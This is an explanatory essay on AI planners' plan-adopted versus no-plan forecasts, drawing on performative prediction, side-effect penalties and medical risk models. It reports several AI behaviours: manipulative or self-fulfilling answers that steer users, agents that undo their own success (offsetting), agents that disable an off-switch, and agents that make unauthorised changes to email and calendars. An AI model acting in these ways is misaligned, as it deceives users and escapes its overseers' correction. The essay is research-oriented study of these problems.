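# Whether an AI planner should predict the world with or without its own plan adopted

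## What does it mean to forecast with or without the plan?

An AI system has to make predictions before it can rank or describe the courses of action it might recommend. It can predict the world in which people take its recommendation, or the world in which nobody ever sees it. These worlds can differ a good deal, and the recommendation itself may cause part of the difference. Researchers in AI safety, machine learning and economics have all encountered this problem, often separately.

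Suppose two thousand drivers on the main road into town use the same navigation app. The main road takes thirty minutes whatever happens. A side road takes ten, plus a minute for every hundred cars that turn onto it. Ten minutes is a correct forecast for the side road as long as none of the drivers sees it. If the app shows it to all of them and they all turn off, the side road takes thirty minutes. The app's developers have to decide which number to use for ranking routes and which to show on the screen.

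A *planner* is an AI system that proposes a course of action for a person or machine to carry out. The navigation app is a simple example. A planner's *plan-adopted forecast* is its prediction of what happens if people read the plan and carry it out (thirty minutes for the app). Its *no-plan forecast* is its prediction of what happens if nobody reads or follows the plan and existing policies continue (ten minutes for the app).

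### Karnofsky's "tool"

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued by email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute, a charity working on the dangers of advanced AI. Their published emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contain a short sketch of a planner in code. The program turns the user's request into a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. For every possible action, it calls a prediction function, whose inputs are the action and a fixed body of data, and scores the predicted outcome. It then reports the action whose outcome scored highest on a display modelled on Google Maps, which breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

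A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky called this kind of program a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter. The agent then executes the action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, who can change the settings or ignore the result. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and displays the best one. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick its user, because neither step is an instruction to maximise anything by influencing the user.

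The prediction function takes an action as input, but Karnofsky did not specify whether that action is "two thousand drivers take the side road" or "the screen shows two thousand drivers the side road". In both cases the function has to predict what the extra cars do to the traffic, but in the second it also has to predict how many drivers will believe the screen. One can read the sketch as leaving the report out of the scoring altogether, because the report comes after the loop has finished. One can also read it as including the report, because in any realistic world where drivers take the side road, something made them do it, and a good enough predictor would include that.

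Tallinn suspected that this was the source of the problem. He called the prediction function "a rug" that hid all the potential issues, and in his last summary of the disagreement he listed manipulative answers among the side effects that Karnofsky would have to rule out. Karnofsky replied that a computer must be able to estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, as people do all the time. That seems right about the calculation, since working out that the side road takes ten minutes doesn't move any cars. But his reply doesn't address what happens once that estimate appears on the screen.

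Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012. His general objection was that the English description made the design sound finished when nobody yet knew how four of its parts would work: how the program understands what the user wants, how it models the world, how it finds a good plan without trying every possible action (which no real program could do), and how it explains the plan. The explanation makes the user's reaction part of what the program calculates. Suppose the programmers turn "describe the consequences to the user" into a quantity for the program to maximise. If the quantity is the match between the user's beliefs and what actually happens, the program can raise it by changing what happens. Yudkowsky took an example from a commenter: a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is near and unavoidable,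 the patient despairs and ends his life, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the quantity is instead how well things turn out for the user, a false report will score higher than a true one whenever it leads the user to make better choices.

Karnofsky could fairly object that his reporting step does not maximise anything of the kind. Yudkowsky's case depends on the claim that somebody would have to build it that way, or nearly so, because a very capable system's plans would be too complicated for a plain printout. He gave the example of a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. People could not check for themselves that the protein would fold as promised. He did not say that any one of these failures was certain.

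*Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) raises possible problems with either way of resolving the ambiguity. A planner that predicts how people will react to its list of plans might keep revising the list until the predicted reaction no longer calls for a change, and the only stable list might be a single plan too seductive to refuse. A planner that predicts people will never carry out certain plans could attach any description to those plans, since nothing would ever contradict it. Armstrong offered both as possibilities to bear in mind and demonstrated neither. Commenters on the post stated the ambiguity more clearly than the post had. A program asked for advice on building a sturdy bridge might print the plan that would give the sturdiest bridge if someone built it, or it might print whatever text makes a sturdy bridge most likely once people have read it.

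### Three worlds

There are at least three worlds to distinguish, though "with" and "without" have so far stood for only two. Suppose a bank supervisor asks a planner what to do about a weak bank, and the planner proposes closing it on Friday. The supervisor may never read the proposal, she may read it, disagree and keep the bank open, or she may read it and close the bank.

A plan can have effects even if the supervisor refuses it, though this is easy to forget because nothing seems to have happened. She has now read a capable system's assessment that the bank is beyond saving, and she may send inspectors. If the proposal leaks, depositors may empty their accounts, and the plan will have done damage without anybody following it. The difference between the world where she never opens the file and the world where she reads the plan and refuses it is the effect of the words alone. Closing the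 bank has further effects. A plan-adopted forecast includes both kinds of effect, and a no-plan forecast includes neither. If a machine carries out the plan directly and no person sees it, the refused-plan case mostly doesn't arise, though people may still react to what the machine does.

In the 1950s, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew a similar distinction between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can alter the course of events (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). The navigation app's ten-minute estimate is a good private prediction.

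The world without the plan still has policies in it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) mentions a forecast of the spread of a disease that sets off drastic public health measures and afterwards appears to have been wrong. If nobody had read that forecast, hospitals would still have treated patients, vaccination programmes would have continued, and parents would have kept feverish children at home. The health ministry would eventually have noticed the rising cases and responded, possibly with the same measures a planner would have proposed. A no-plan forecast has to include all of this, because it predicts what people do without this particular plan, not what happens if everybody does nothing. The distinction matters most when the no-plan world serves as the *baseline* for measuring a plan's effects. If the forecaster leaves existing practice out of the baseline,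 the plan gets credit for work that people would have done anyway.

### Some notation

Let Y be an outcome, say a trip of more than twenty minutes, and let A be an action, say a thousand extra cars using the side road. The *conditional probability* P(Y | A) is the chance of Y given that one has learned that A happened. P(Y | do(A)) is the chance of Y under an *intervention*, written do(A), in which somebody sets A from outside. The two probabilities differ when something else affects both A and Y. If drivers have mostly crowded onto the side road on snowy mornings, trips on those mornings were slow partly because of the snow. P(Y | A) is then higher than P(Y | do(A)), the chance of a slow trip if a dispatcher sends the same cars there whatever the weather.

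A *conditional forecast* is a set of predictions, one for each action that somebody might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) writes the prediction for action a as F(Y | A = a) and grades only the prediction for the action taken, so the others are never compared with an outcome.

A *performative prediction* changes the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning, where engineers had mostly handled the resulting shifts in data by retraining their models. In the simplest notation, y = R(ŷ), where ŷ is the published prediction, y is the outcome, and the response function R describes how the outcome depends on the prediction. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more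 likely to watch it, and the prediction is *self-fulfilling*. Traffic predictions tend to be *self-negating*, because drivers move to the roads that are forecast to be clear.

Suppose that one hundred of the app's drivers turn off for every minute the announced time would save them. Announcing ŷ minutes then sends 100 × (30 − ŷ) cars onto the side road, where the trip takes R(ŷ) = 10 + (30 − ŷ) = 40 − ŷ minutes. If the app announces ten minutes, the trip takes thirty, and if it announces thirty, nobody turns off and the trip takes ten. If it announces twenty, a thousand drivers turn off and the trip takes twenty. Twenty is a *self-consistent forecast*, one that is still correct after people have read and reacted to it, and mathematically it is a fixed point, ŷ = R(ŷ). It differs from both the no-plan forecast and the forecast in which everybody follows the advice, because at twenty minutes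 only half the drivers take the detour.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that no economic forecast could stay correct once published, because any forecast with authority and reach would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that if the outcome lies within bounds and R is continuous, R must have a fixed point, a prediction that equals the outcome it leads to. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the one-dimensional argument with a drawing. Predictions run along the bottom of a square and outcomes up the side, and R is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. The line must touch the diagonal, where prediction and outcome are equal.

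When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, more than one forecast can be accurate. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true chance of a run therefore depends on p, and can be written f(p). With the function they chose, the published probability equals the true chance, f(p) = p, at 10%, 60% and 90%. These values are called fixed points. Treutlein and Hudson apply the same notion to an *oracle*, an AI system restricted to answering questions, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*.

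The last term is the *proper scoring rule*, a formula for grading forecasts under which honest reporting gets the highest expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of reporting p when the true probabilities are q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if every report other than q scores lower. One example is the quadratic rule, which gives a score of twice the probability forecast for the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. If the chance of rain is 70%, reporting 70% scores 0.58 on average and reporting 90% scores 0.50. Another example is the logarithmic rule, which is the standard training objective of large language models with the sign reversed.

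### Which world, and what reward

The proviso in that definition involves two questions that people tend to conflate. One is which world the forecast describes, and the other is whether training rewards the system for its forecast's effects on the world. When predictions are performative, the expected score becomes S(p, f(p)), where p is both the report and a cause of the outcome used to score it.

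Suppose the newspaper in the bank case specifies that it wants the probability of a run given that readers see the forecast. Three answers are still correct: 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic rule, 10% and 90% each earn an expected score of 0.82, and 60% earns 0.52. A system that chooses its report to maximise its score after publication therefore has no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which makes a run unlikely, to the 90% forecast, which makes one likely. It can score even higher by reporting that a run is certain. The actual probability, according to the function, is then 94.6%, and the expected score is 0.892, higher than for any of the three correct answers.

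Oesterheld and colleagues also describe procedures that let the forecast influence the outcome but change how the forecaster is rewarded. The trainer holds the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the report to match them, then lets readers respond, and repeats. In the same bank example, a first report below 60% drifts to 10% and one above 60% drifts to 90%. The final report is honest either way, but which one the process reaches depends on the first report, not on which would score better.

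Hardt and Mendler-Dünner have names for the two ways of getting a low error. Let θ be a new model, φ the model now in use, and D(θ) the data that appear once people respond to θ. The error of θ after release splits into

Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Learning reduces the first term by fitting the model to the world as it stands, while steering reduces the bracket by moving the world to where the model's errors are smaller. Steering can be well intentioned. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) starts from decision-makers who want both to steer people towards good outcomes and to forecast accurately, and who find that these goals conflict.

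A developer can also want the system to predict one world and, without noticing, reward it for predicting another. Suppose the navigation company labels its number "time if nobody diverts" but grades the app on the trip times it measures after drivers have seen the number. The correct number under that label is ten, but the app minimizes its error by announcing twenty. To get ten, the company would have to grade the app on mornings when no driver saw its forecast. This is roughly the idea of the *counterfactual oracle*, an oracle trained to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

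## Which harms does each forecast show, and which does it hide?

A perfectly accurate forecast of just one world, with the plan or without it, can still leave out a harm that matters to the choice of plan. Suppose a town is short of water and a planner proposes rationing, under which the water company would lower the pressure in the mains and cut off each district in turn. The hospital stands on a hill, where the pressure fails first. The risks for the summer, which are invented for this example, depend on what the town does with the plan.

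| What the town does | Risk that taps run dry | Risk that the hospital loses pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the plan | 30% | 1% |
| The council announces it but does not enforce it | 45% | 2% |
| The water company carries it out | 10% | 6% |

An announcement without enforcement is worse than silence, because people who hear that rationing is coming fill their bathtubs.

The no-plan forecast is 30% and 1%. It shows the harm the council can expect if it does nothing, which is a good reason to act. It leaves out the plan's side effects, so it would be the same even if the planner had proposed cutting off the hospital altogether.

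The plan-adopted forecast is 10% and 6%. It shows the danger to the hospital, but not that the plan adds five of the six percentage points. An official who sees only the 6% might mistake it for the ordinary risk of a dry summer and never ask whether the company could run a separate pipe up the hill. She also can't tell from the 10% alone that the plan helps.

Subtracting one forecast from the other shows that the plan lowers the risk of dry taps by 20 points and raises the risk at the hospital by 5. The council can skip the subtraction if it is choosing between two rationing plans by their hospital risk, because taking one point off both doesn't change their order. It needs the no-plan figures if doing nothing is an option, or if it wants to hold the planner responsible only for harm the plan causes.

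Even together, the two forecasts leave out the hoarding. Suppose the council announces the plan and enforces it with probability q. The risk of dry taps is then (45 − 35q)%, which is below 30% only if q is greater than 3/7, or about 43%. The hospital's risk is (2 + 4q)%, which is above 1% for any q. This calculation still assumes that the plan is either fully adopted or not adopted at all. If the company lowers the pressure everywhere but only half the households save water, the hospital could be worse off than in any row of the table.

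### Compared with what?

Researchers trying to stop AI agents from doing collateral damage ran into the same choice of comparison world. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A programmer who rewards an agent for carrying a box across a room may forget to mention the vase in its path, and nobody can list everything that the agent should leave alone. One remedy is to subtract a general penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

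r − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ is the baseline state. The function d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The paper's choice of d, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. Breaking a vase, for example, puts every state with an intact vase out of reach.

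They compared three choices of s′: the world as it was when the agent started, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, and the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Using the starting state as the baseline requires no forecast, but it ignores that the world changes by itself. The standard demonstration is a small grid world called Sushi, in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry human. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. On a scale from 0 (the unwanted behaviour) to 1 (the best), an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. An agent with a relative reachability penalty measured from the starting state scored 0, because it took the dish away to prevent the irreversible change of the human eating it. A water planner with this baseline would be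 penalised for every litre that anyone drank after the first of June, and could reduce the penalty by stopping people from drinking.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the starting-state baseline in a much larger world. SafeLife is a game in which patterns of cells live and die by fixed rules, and its side-effect score compares the final pattern with the one that would have formed without the agent. In the three tasks where the patterns mostly stood still, penalizing any change from the starting state kept side effects low but reduced the agent's reward. In the task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

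Comparing outcomes with the world where the agent never acts removes its reason to take the sushi, since the human eats the sushi in that world too. This baseline is the closest equivalent of a no-plan forecast. It fails when the agent's job is to make something better. In the Vase world, a belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Agents with this baseline lifted the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. Researchers call this *offsetting*. Krakovna and colleagues found it with nearly every penalty they tried. The exceptions were penalties that counted only irreversible losses, which don't apply to lifting the vase because the agent can always undo it. A water planner with the same incentive might save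 the reservoir, collect the reward and then drain it.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once an agent has taken a vase off a conveyor belt, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. A revision of the relative reachability paper adopted a variant of this baseline. Turner and colleagues tested agents in five small grid worlds, and the agent with the stepwise baseline behaved well in all five. The agent that used the starting state as its baseline blocked a pallet on its way to a human. The agent whose baseline was the world in which it had never acted rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt.

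In one of the five tests, an off-switch ends the run unless the agent disables it within two steps. The agents that left the switch alone had a penalty that counted any change in what they could achieve, gains as well as losses, compared with a world where they did nothing. In that world the switch shuts the agent down, so staying on is a large change. When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled the switch, because staying on takes away none of its abilities. The evidence conflicts for penalties measured against the starting state. Turner's agent disabled the switch, while those of Krakovna and colleagues did not.

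The stepwise comparison can miss delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will hit the ground whether or not the agent does anything in the last second, so the comparison at that step shows no difference. The usual fix is to simulate both worlds forward, with the agent doing nothing further in either, and compare what happens later.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that this repair is incomplete. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The simulation correctly predicts the broken vase when the agent opens the door, and the agent receives the penalty then. Closing the door afterwards does not cancel that penalty. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open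 adds no further penalty.

The paper therefore recommended going back to the never-acted baseline. To prevent offsetting, the programmer would reward the agent for every moment the rescued vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) doubted that this would work in general. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its success may also be large enough to outweigh the side effects of that success. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the job also has a reason to avoid being switched off. They called offsetting an unsolved problem and suggested using a causal graph to separate the effects of reaching the goal, which the agent should leave alone, from the effects of the steps toward it, which the agent may repair.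 In the town, the full reservoir is an effect of reaching the goal, while the hospital's low pressure is an effect of the steps.

### What "doing nothing" means

All of this assumes that we can say what the world would look like without the agent's action. In a grid world, an agent that does nothing stays where it is, but a driver who does nothing on a motorway crashes. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an agent driving along a winding road would pay no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because at every moment the comparison is with a world where it does nothing and crashes. They thought a better baseline would be something like following the road, though this is hard to define for tasks in general. Leaving existing practice out of a no-plan forecast is the same mistake. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, whose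 baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. Someone is still in control in that comparison world, although Kosoy's baseline is meant for judging performance, not measuring side effects.

Chance also complicates the comparison, because in a world as sensitive as the real one, any action changes thousands of details, eventually including the weather. If we compare two exact histories, everything looks like a side effect. Lindner and colleagues favoured an earlier suggestion to compare probabilities instead, as the water table does. But increases and decreases in probability can cancel out. Krakovna and colleagues (in the 2020 paper) imagine a human who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. An agent that prevented all those accidents but broke the vase in an equal number of other cases would leave the probability at 10%. The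 five extra points at the hospital are also a net figure, so the plan might prevent the old one-point risk and create six points of new risk.

### From grid worlds to office software

Side-effect penalties have not been easy to apply to the systems people now use. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that they suit only fairly simple settings, such as grid worlds, because they require the state of the environment to be observable. The debate over baselines within that tradition has also advanced little. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) still chooses the stepwise baseline, for the same reasons as before. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. Its baseline is a designated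 cautious action, such as deferring or doing nothing, and it measures deviation by how much overseers' scores change.

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for side effects in language-model agents when evaluating a finished system, not when training it. An evaluator can avoid the counterfactual by listing what the agent may change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, using a program to compare every change the agent made with the changes the user authorised. Of 2,211 runs by eleven models, 15.2% included at least one unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes were guesses, such as forwarding one of two emails with the same subject instead of asking which one the user meant. On the tasks with no such ambiguity, 4.1% of successful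 runs still included an unauthorised change.

A list of permissions needs no forecast, and it can't lead an agent to take away anyone's sushi. But permitted actions can still cause harm. If the council authorises the water company to lower the pressure, the hospital loses its water even though every valve the company closes is on the list.

### Is the no-plan forecaster more reckless?

A planner with only a no-plan forecast is the more dangerous kind if it has no other information about what its plans do. Its forecast is the same for every plan. If it treats 1% as the hospital's risk under each of them, it has no reason to prefer a careful plan to one that cuts the hospital off, and it will choose on other grounds, such as cost.

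Such a planner would also be close to useless, since it could not tell which plan saves water. A more realistic design leaves out only some of the consequences. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes agents that choose the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world and then perform it in the real one. In one design, the altered world has no working stop button, so the agent has no direct reason to prevent anyone from pressing the real one. Holtman notes that an indirect reason can remain, for instance if the agent's best plan involves threatening people who could otherwise stop it. In another design, the agent plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, which rules out long schemes but also hides any later damage.

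A water planner built this way could forecast the valves closing and the pressure falling, but leave out how people react to the announcement. Its forecast would show most of the extra risk to the hospital, and it would have no incentive to frighten people into saving water. But it would miss the hoarding that the announcement causes. Leaving out an effect can therefore make a planner safer if the effect is a way to manipulate people, or more dangerous if it is a harm.

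A planner can forecast the harm its plan would cause and still recommend the plan. The 6% matters only if the planner's objective includes hospital pressure or someone reviewing the plan considers it. A planner that scores plans only by dry taps will still recommend the rationing.

A planner that tries to avoid side effects can also interfere needlessly. In 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave agents extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Agents without this reward caused one, one, two and three side effects per run in four test worlds. Agents with it caused none in the three worlds small enough for an exact calculation, but they took the sushi, because a future task might need it. The researchers then added a baseline in which the agent never acted, so that agents ignored tasks that would have become impossible anyway. These agents left the sushi alone and still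 caused no side effects. When a neural network approximated the reward, the baseline cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per run and left the number of side effects unchanged. These are toy worlds, but they show that agents can cause side effects by ignoring lasting consequences, and can interfere when they consider those consequences without a no-plan comparison.

The evidence from language-model agents is more mixed. *SafePred* (2026) tests a guard that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions on a computer, and reports that such guards recognise long-term risks better than guards that only react. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with no forecast, agents given a forecast as advice, and agents whose actions a forecast could block. In office-style tasks, blocking raised the safety score of all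 four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, while advice raised it for two and lowered it for two. In simulated household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33% for one model and lowered it for the other three.

The forecasts were weaker at longer horizons, where delayed harm would appear. Some of the safety gains also remained when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the forecasts. In those cases the benefit may have come from making the agent stop and reconsider, since it can't have come from the forecasts' content. The tests compared having a forecast with having none, so they don't show how a plan-adopted forecast compares with a no-plan one. They still count against the assumption that a planner will avoid the damage it predicts.

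A defender of the no-plan forecaster can reply that a person can read the plan and work out the effects that the forecast leaves out. For a simple plan, this is probably true. The town's water engineer could read "30% and 1%" and the plan, remember that the hospital is on a hill, and work out how the plan would affect it. This gets harder as plans become more complicated, and nobody could work out the effects of something like Yudkowsky's DNA sequence by reading it.

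The information missing from the no-plan forecast is harder to find. An official who has the plan-adopted forecast needs to know how often the hospital loses pressure in an ordinary dry summer, and the water company probably has records, whereas one who has the no-plan forecast needs to know the effects of a plan that nobody has tried. To that extent, the charge that the no-plan forecaster is reckless seems fair. If a machine carries out the plan directly, there may be no official to find the missing information in either case, which is one reason for designs in which the system itself checks whether answering would do more harm than abstaining.

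The advantage of having records doesn't last. If the town follows the planner every dry summer for ten years, the company will have no recent figures for a dry summer without rationing, so the official will have nothing to subtract. Hospitals that use prediction models to decide whom to treat already face this problem.

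## What has happened where forecasts already guide decisions?

A hospital's records show how patients fared under the treatments their doctors chose. A model trained on those records without treatment as an input gives a no-plan forecast for each new patient, which is the risk if doctors keep choosing treatments as before. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls this the risk "under current care". A very accurate forecast of this risk can still be a poor guide to changing the care.

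### The asthma patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for people who are not very ill, safer. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records they reached an *AUC* of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weights for the patient's characteristics. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen patient who lived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

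*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that produced readable rules from patient records, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than the rest. The rule was true of the records, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that had kept these patients' death rate low.

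No hospital did so. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it. They rejected the networks anyway, because nobody could inspect them for other patterns of this kind. For example, the networks might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they got especially aggressive treatment. The researchers used logistic regression instead, which had made the same mistake about asthma, but in a weight that anyone could see and change. The case is therefore a near miss, and it is evidence of what a model can learn from records, not of how often hospitals have hurt people by acting on what a model learned.

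Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on 14,199 of the pneumonia patients, and asthma again appeared protective. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, and the researchers suspected the same cause. They proposed deleting such terms or redrawing them by hand. This is a sensible safety measure, but the edited model no longer predicts the risk under current care, and nobody has estimated the risk at home either.

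British doctors use QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, to help decide who should take statins. Its developers did not account for statins that patients began taking during the study. According to van Geloven and colleagues, a person may therefore have a low score because similar people in the study started treatment, and her risk without statins could be higher.

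### When the forecast comes true

If a hospital had sent the asthma patients home, more of them would have died than the model predicted, and someone would probably have noticed. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, point out that a mistaken prediction of high risk is harder to catch, because withholding help can make the prediction come true.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work through a hypothetical case of this kind. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, to relieve their symptoms. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise giving it to fewer people. The centre decides to keep it for those likely to live longest, and its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the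 tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them worse odds and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. In the formal version of the example, the slow-growing tumours don't respond at all, so the centre now treats only the patients whom the treatment cannot help.

Suppose there are a hundred patients of each kind. The numbers here are invented.

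| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, twenty more people have died within six months, but the model better distinguishes those who will live from those who will die, so anyone who judged the policy by the model's AUC would call it a success.

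The paper's definitions make this precise. Let f(x) be the model's predicted probability of the outcome for patients with feature x, and let λ be a threshold. The old policy is π₀, and the new policy π_f treats a patient only if f(x) > λ. When the outcome Y = 1 is a good one, such as survival, the model is *harmful* to a group if

p_f(Y = 1 | X = x) < p₀(Y = 1 | X = x),

which means that the group does worse under the new policy than under the old. The model and threshold are *self-fulfilling* if the AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. This is a looser sense of the word than the usual one, since it concerns how well the model ranks patients and does not require each prediction to come true.

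The main theorem shows that some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling, even in a deliberately simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, which splits patients into two groups. Doctors used to treat everybody or nobody and now treat only one group, while the mix of patients stays the same. For example, if a treatment helps both groups, and doctors who used to give it to everyone now reserve it for patients with a good prognosis, the model is always self-fulfilling and always harms the patients who lose the treatment, however accurate it was on the old records.

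The AUC goes up when the gap between the two groups widens. Either the group with the better prognosis has improved or the other group has got worse, and to know which, one has to know whose treatment changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possibilities:

| Doctors used to treat | They now treat | If the AUC rises, the change was | If the AUC falls, the change was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good prognosis | Harmful | Beneficial |
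| No one | Patients with a good prognosis | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row includes the ordinary case in which the model helps patients. Doctors start giving an effective drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, and those people have fewer heart attacks. The model then looks worse because their heart attack rate is now similar to everyone else's. A hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw the model for that reason.

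Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues simulated a large grid of artificial cases, described in their 2023 preprint, to see whether harmful, self-fulfilling models arise only under extreme conditions. In the simulations, a patient with neither the feature nor the treatment has a 38% chance of the outcome. The treatment can multiply the odds by anything from 0.4 to 2.5, and at the top of that range the chance rises to 60%. Even among treatments that help on average, some settings produced a model that was both harmful and self-fulfilling, and the AUC could rise by more than 0.1. This also happened when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. The problem therefore doesn't require unusual drugs or patients, but the simulations can't show how common it is in hospitals, because the researchers chose the grid themselves.

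### What calibration reveals

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A model is *calibrated* if its percentages are right, meaning that 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of an outcome have that outcome. The radiotherapy model is not calibrated after deployment, because it still gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% of them survive.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result about this. Take a model that is calibrated on the old records, in the same simple setting. It stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either the treatment has not changed or the treatment makes no difference. The proof rests on one equation. Write p(Y₁ = 1 | x) for the chance of the outcome with treatment and p(Y₀ = 1 | x) for the chance without it. The change in a group's outcomes is then

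[π_f(x) − π₀(x)] × [p(Y₁ = 1 | x) − p(Y₀ = 1 | x)].

The first bracket is the change in treatment and the second is the treatment's effect. If their product is zero in every group, the model has not changed outcomes. If a hospital finds that its model is as well calibrated as ever, the model may be having no effect on outcomes.

The equation also implies that, if nothing else has changed, the gap between what the model predicted for a group and what happened to it is the effect of the new policy on that group. In the radiotherapy example, this is a loss of 20 percentage points. Real hospitals also get new drugs, new staff and different patients, so this before-and-after comparison is weak evidence. It is still more relevant than the AUC, which doesn't measure the policy's effect. The paper found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrated on predictive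 performance, which is not enough to catch such a harmful model.

A self-fulfilling forecast also makes it harder to learn whether treatment would work. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies patients a form of artificial lung support if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The technology may improve enough to save some of them, but nobody would find out, because no such patient receives it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That would limit how much a model learns from the effects of its own predictions, but it would leave the model with less data and would not show whether untreated patients could have survived with treatment.

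### Predicting the outcome under each treatment

Both groups of medical researchers recommend predicting what would happen under each treatment the doctor might choose. In the notation introduced earlier, the model estimates P(Y | do(treat), x) and P(Y | do(don't treat), x) separately. The radiotherapy centre would then see a predicted survival rate of 60% with or without treatment for slow-growing tumours, and 40% with treatment and 20% without it for fast-growing ones. It could spare patients with slow-growing tumours the side effects without lowering their survival rate.

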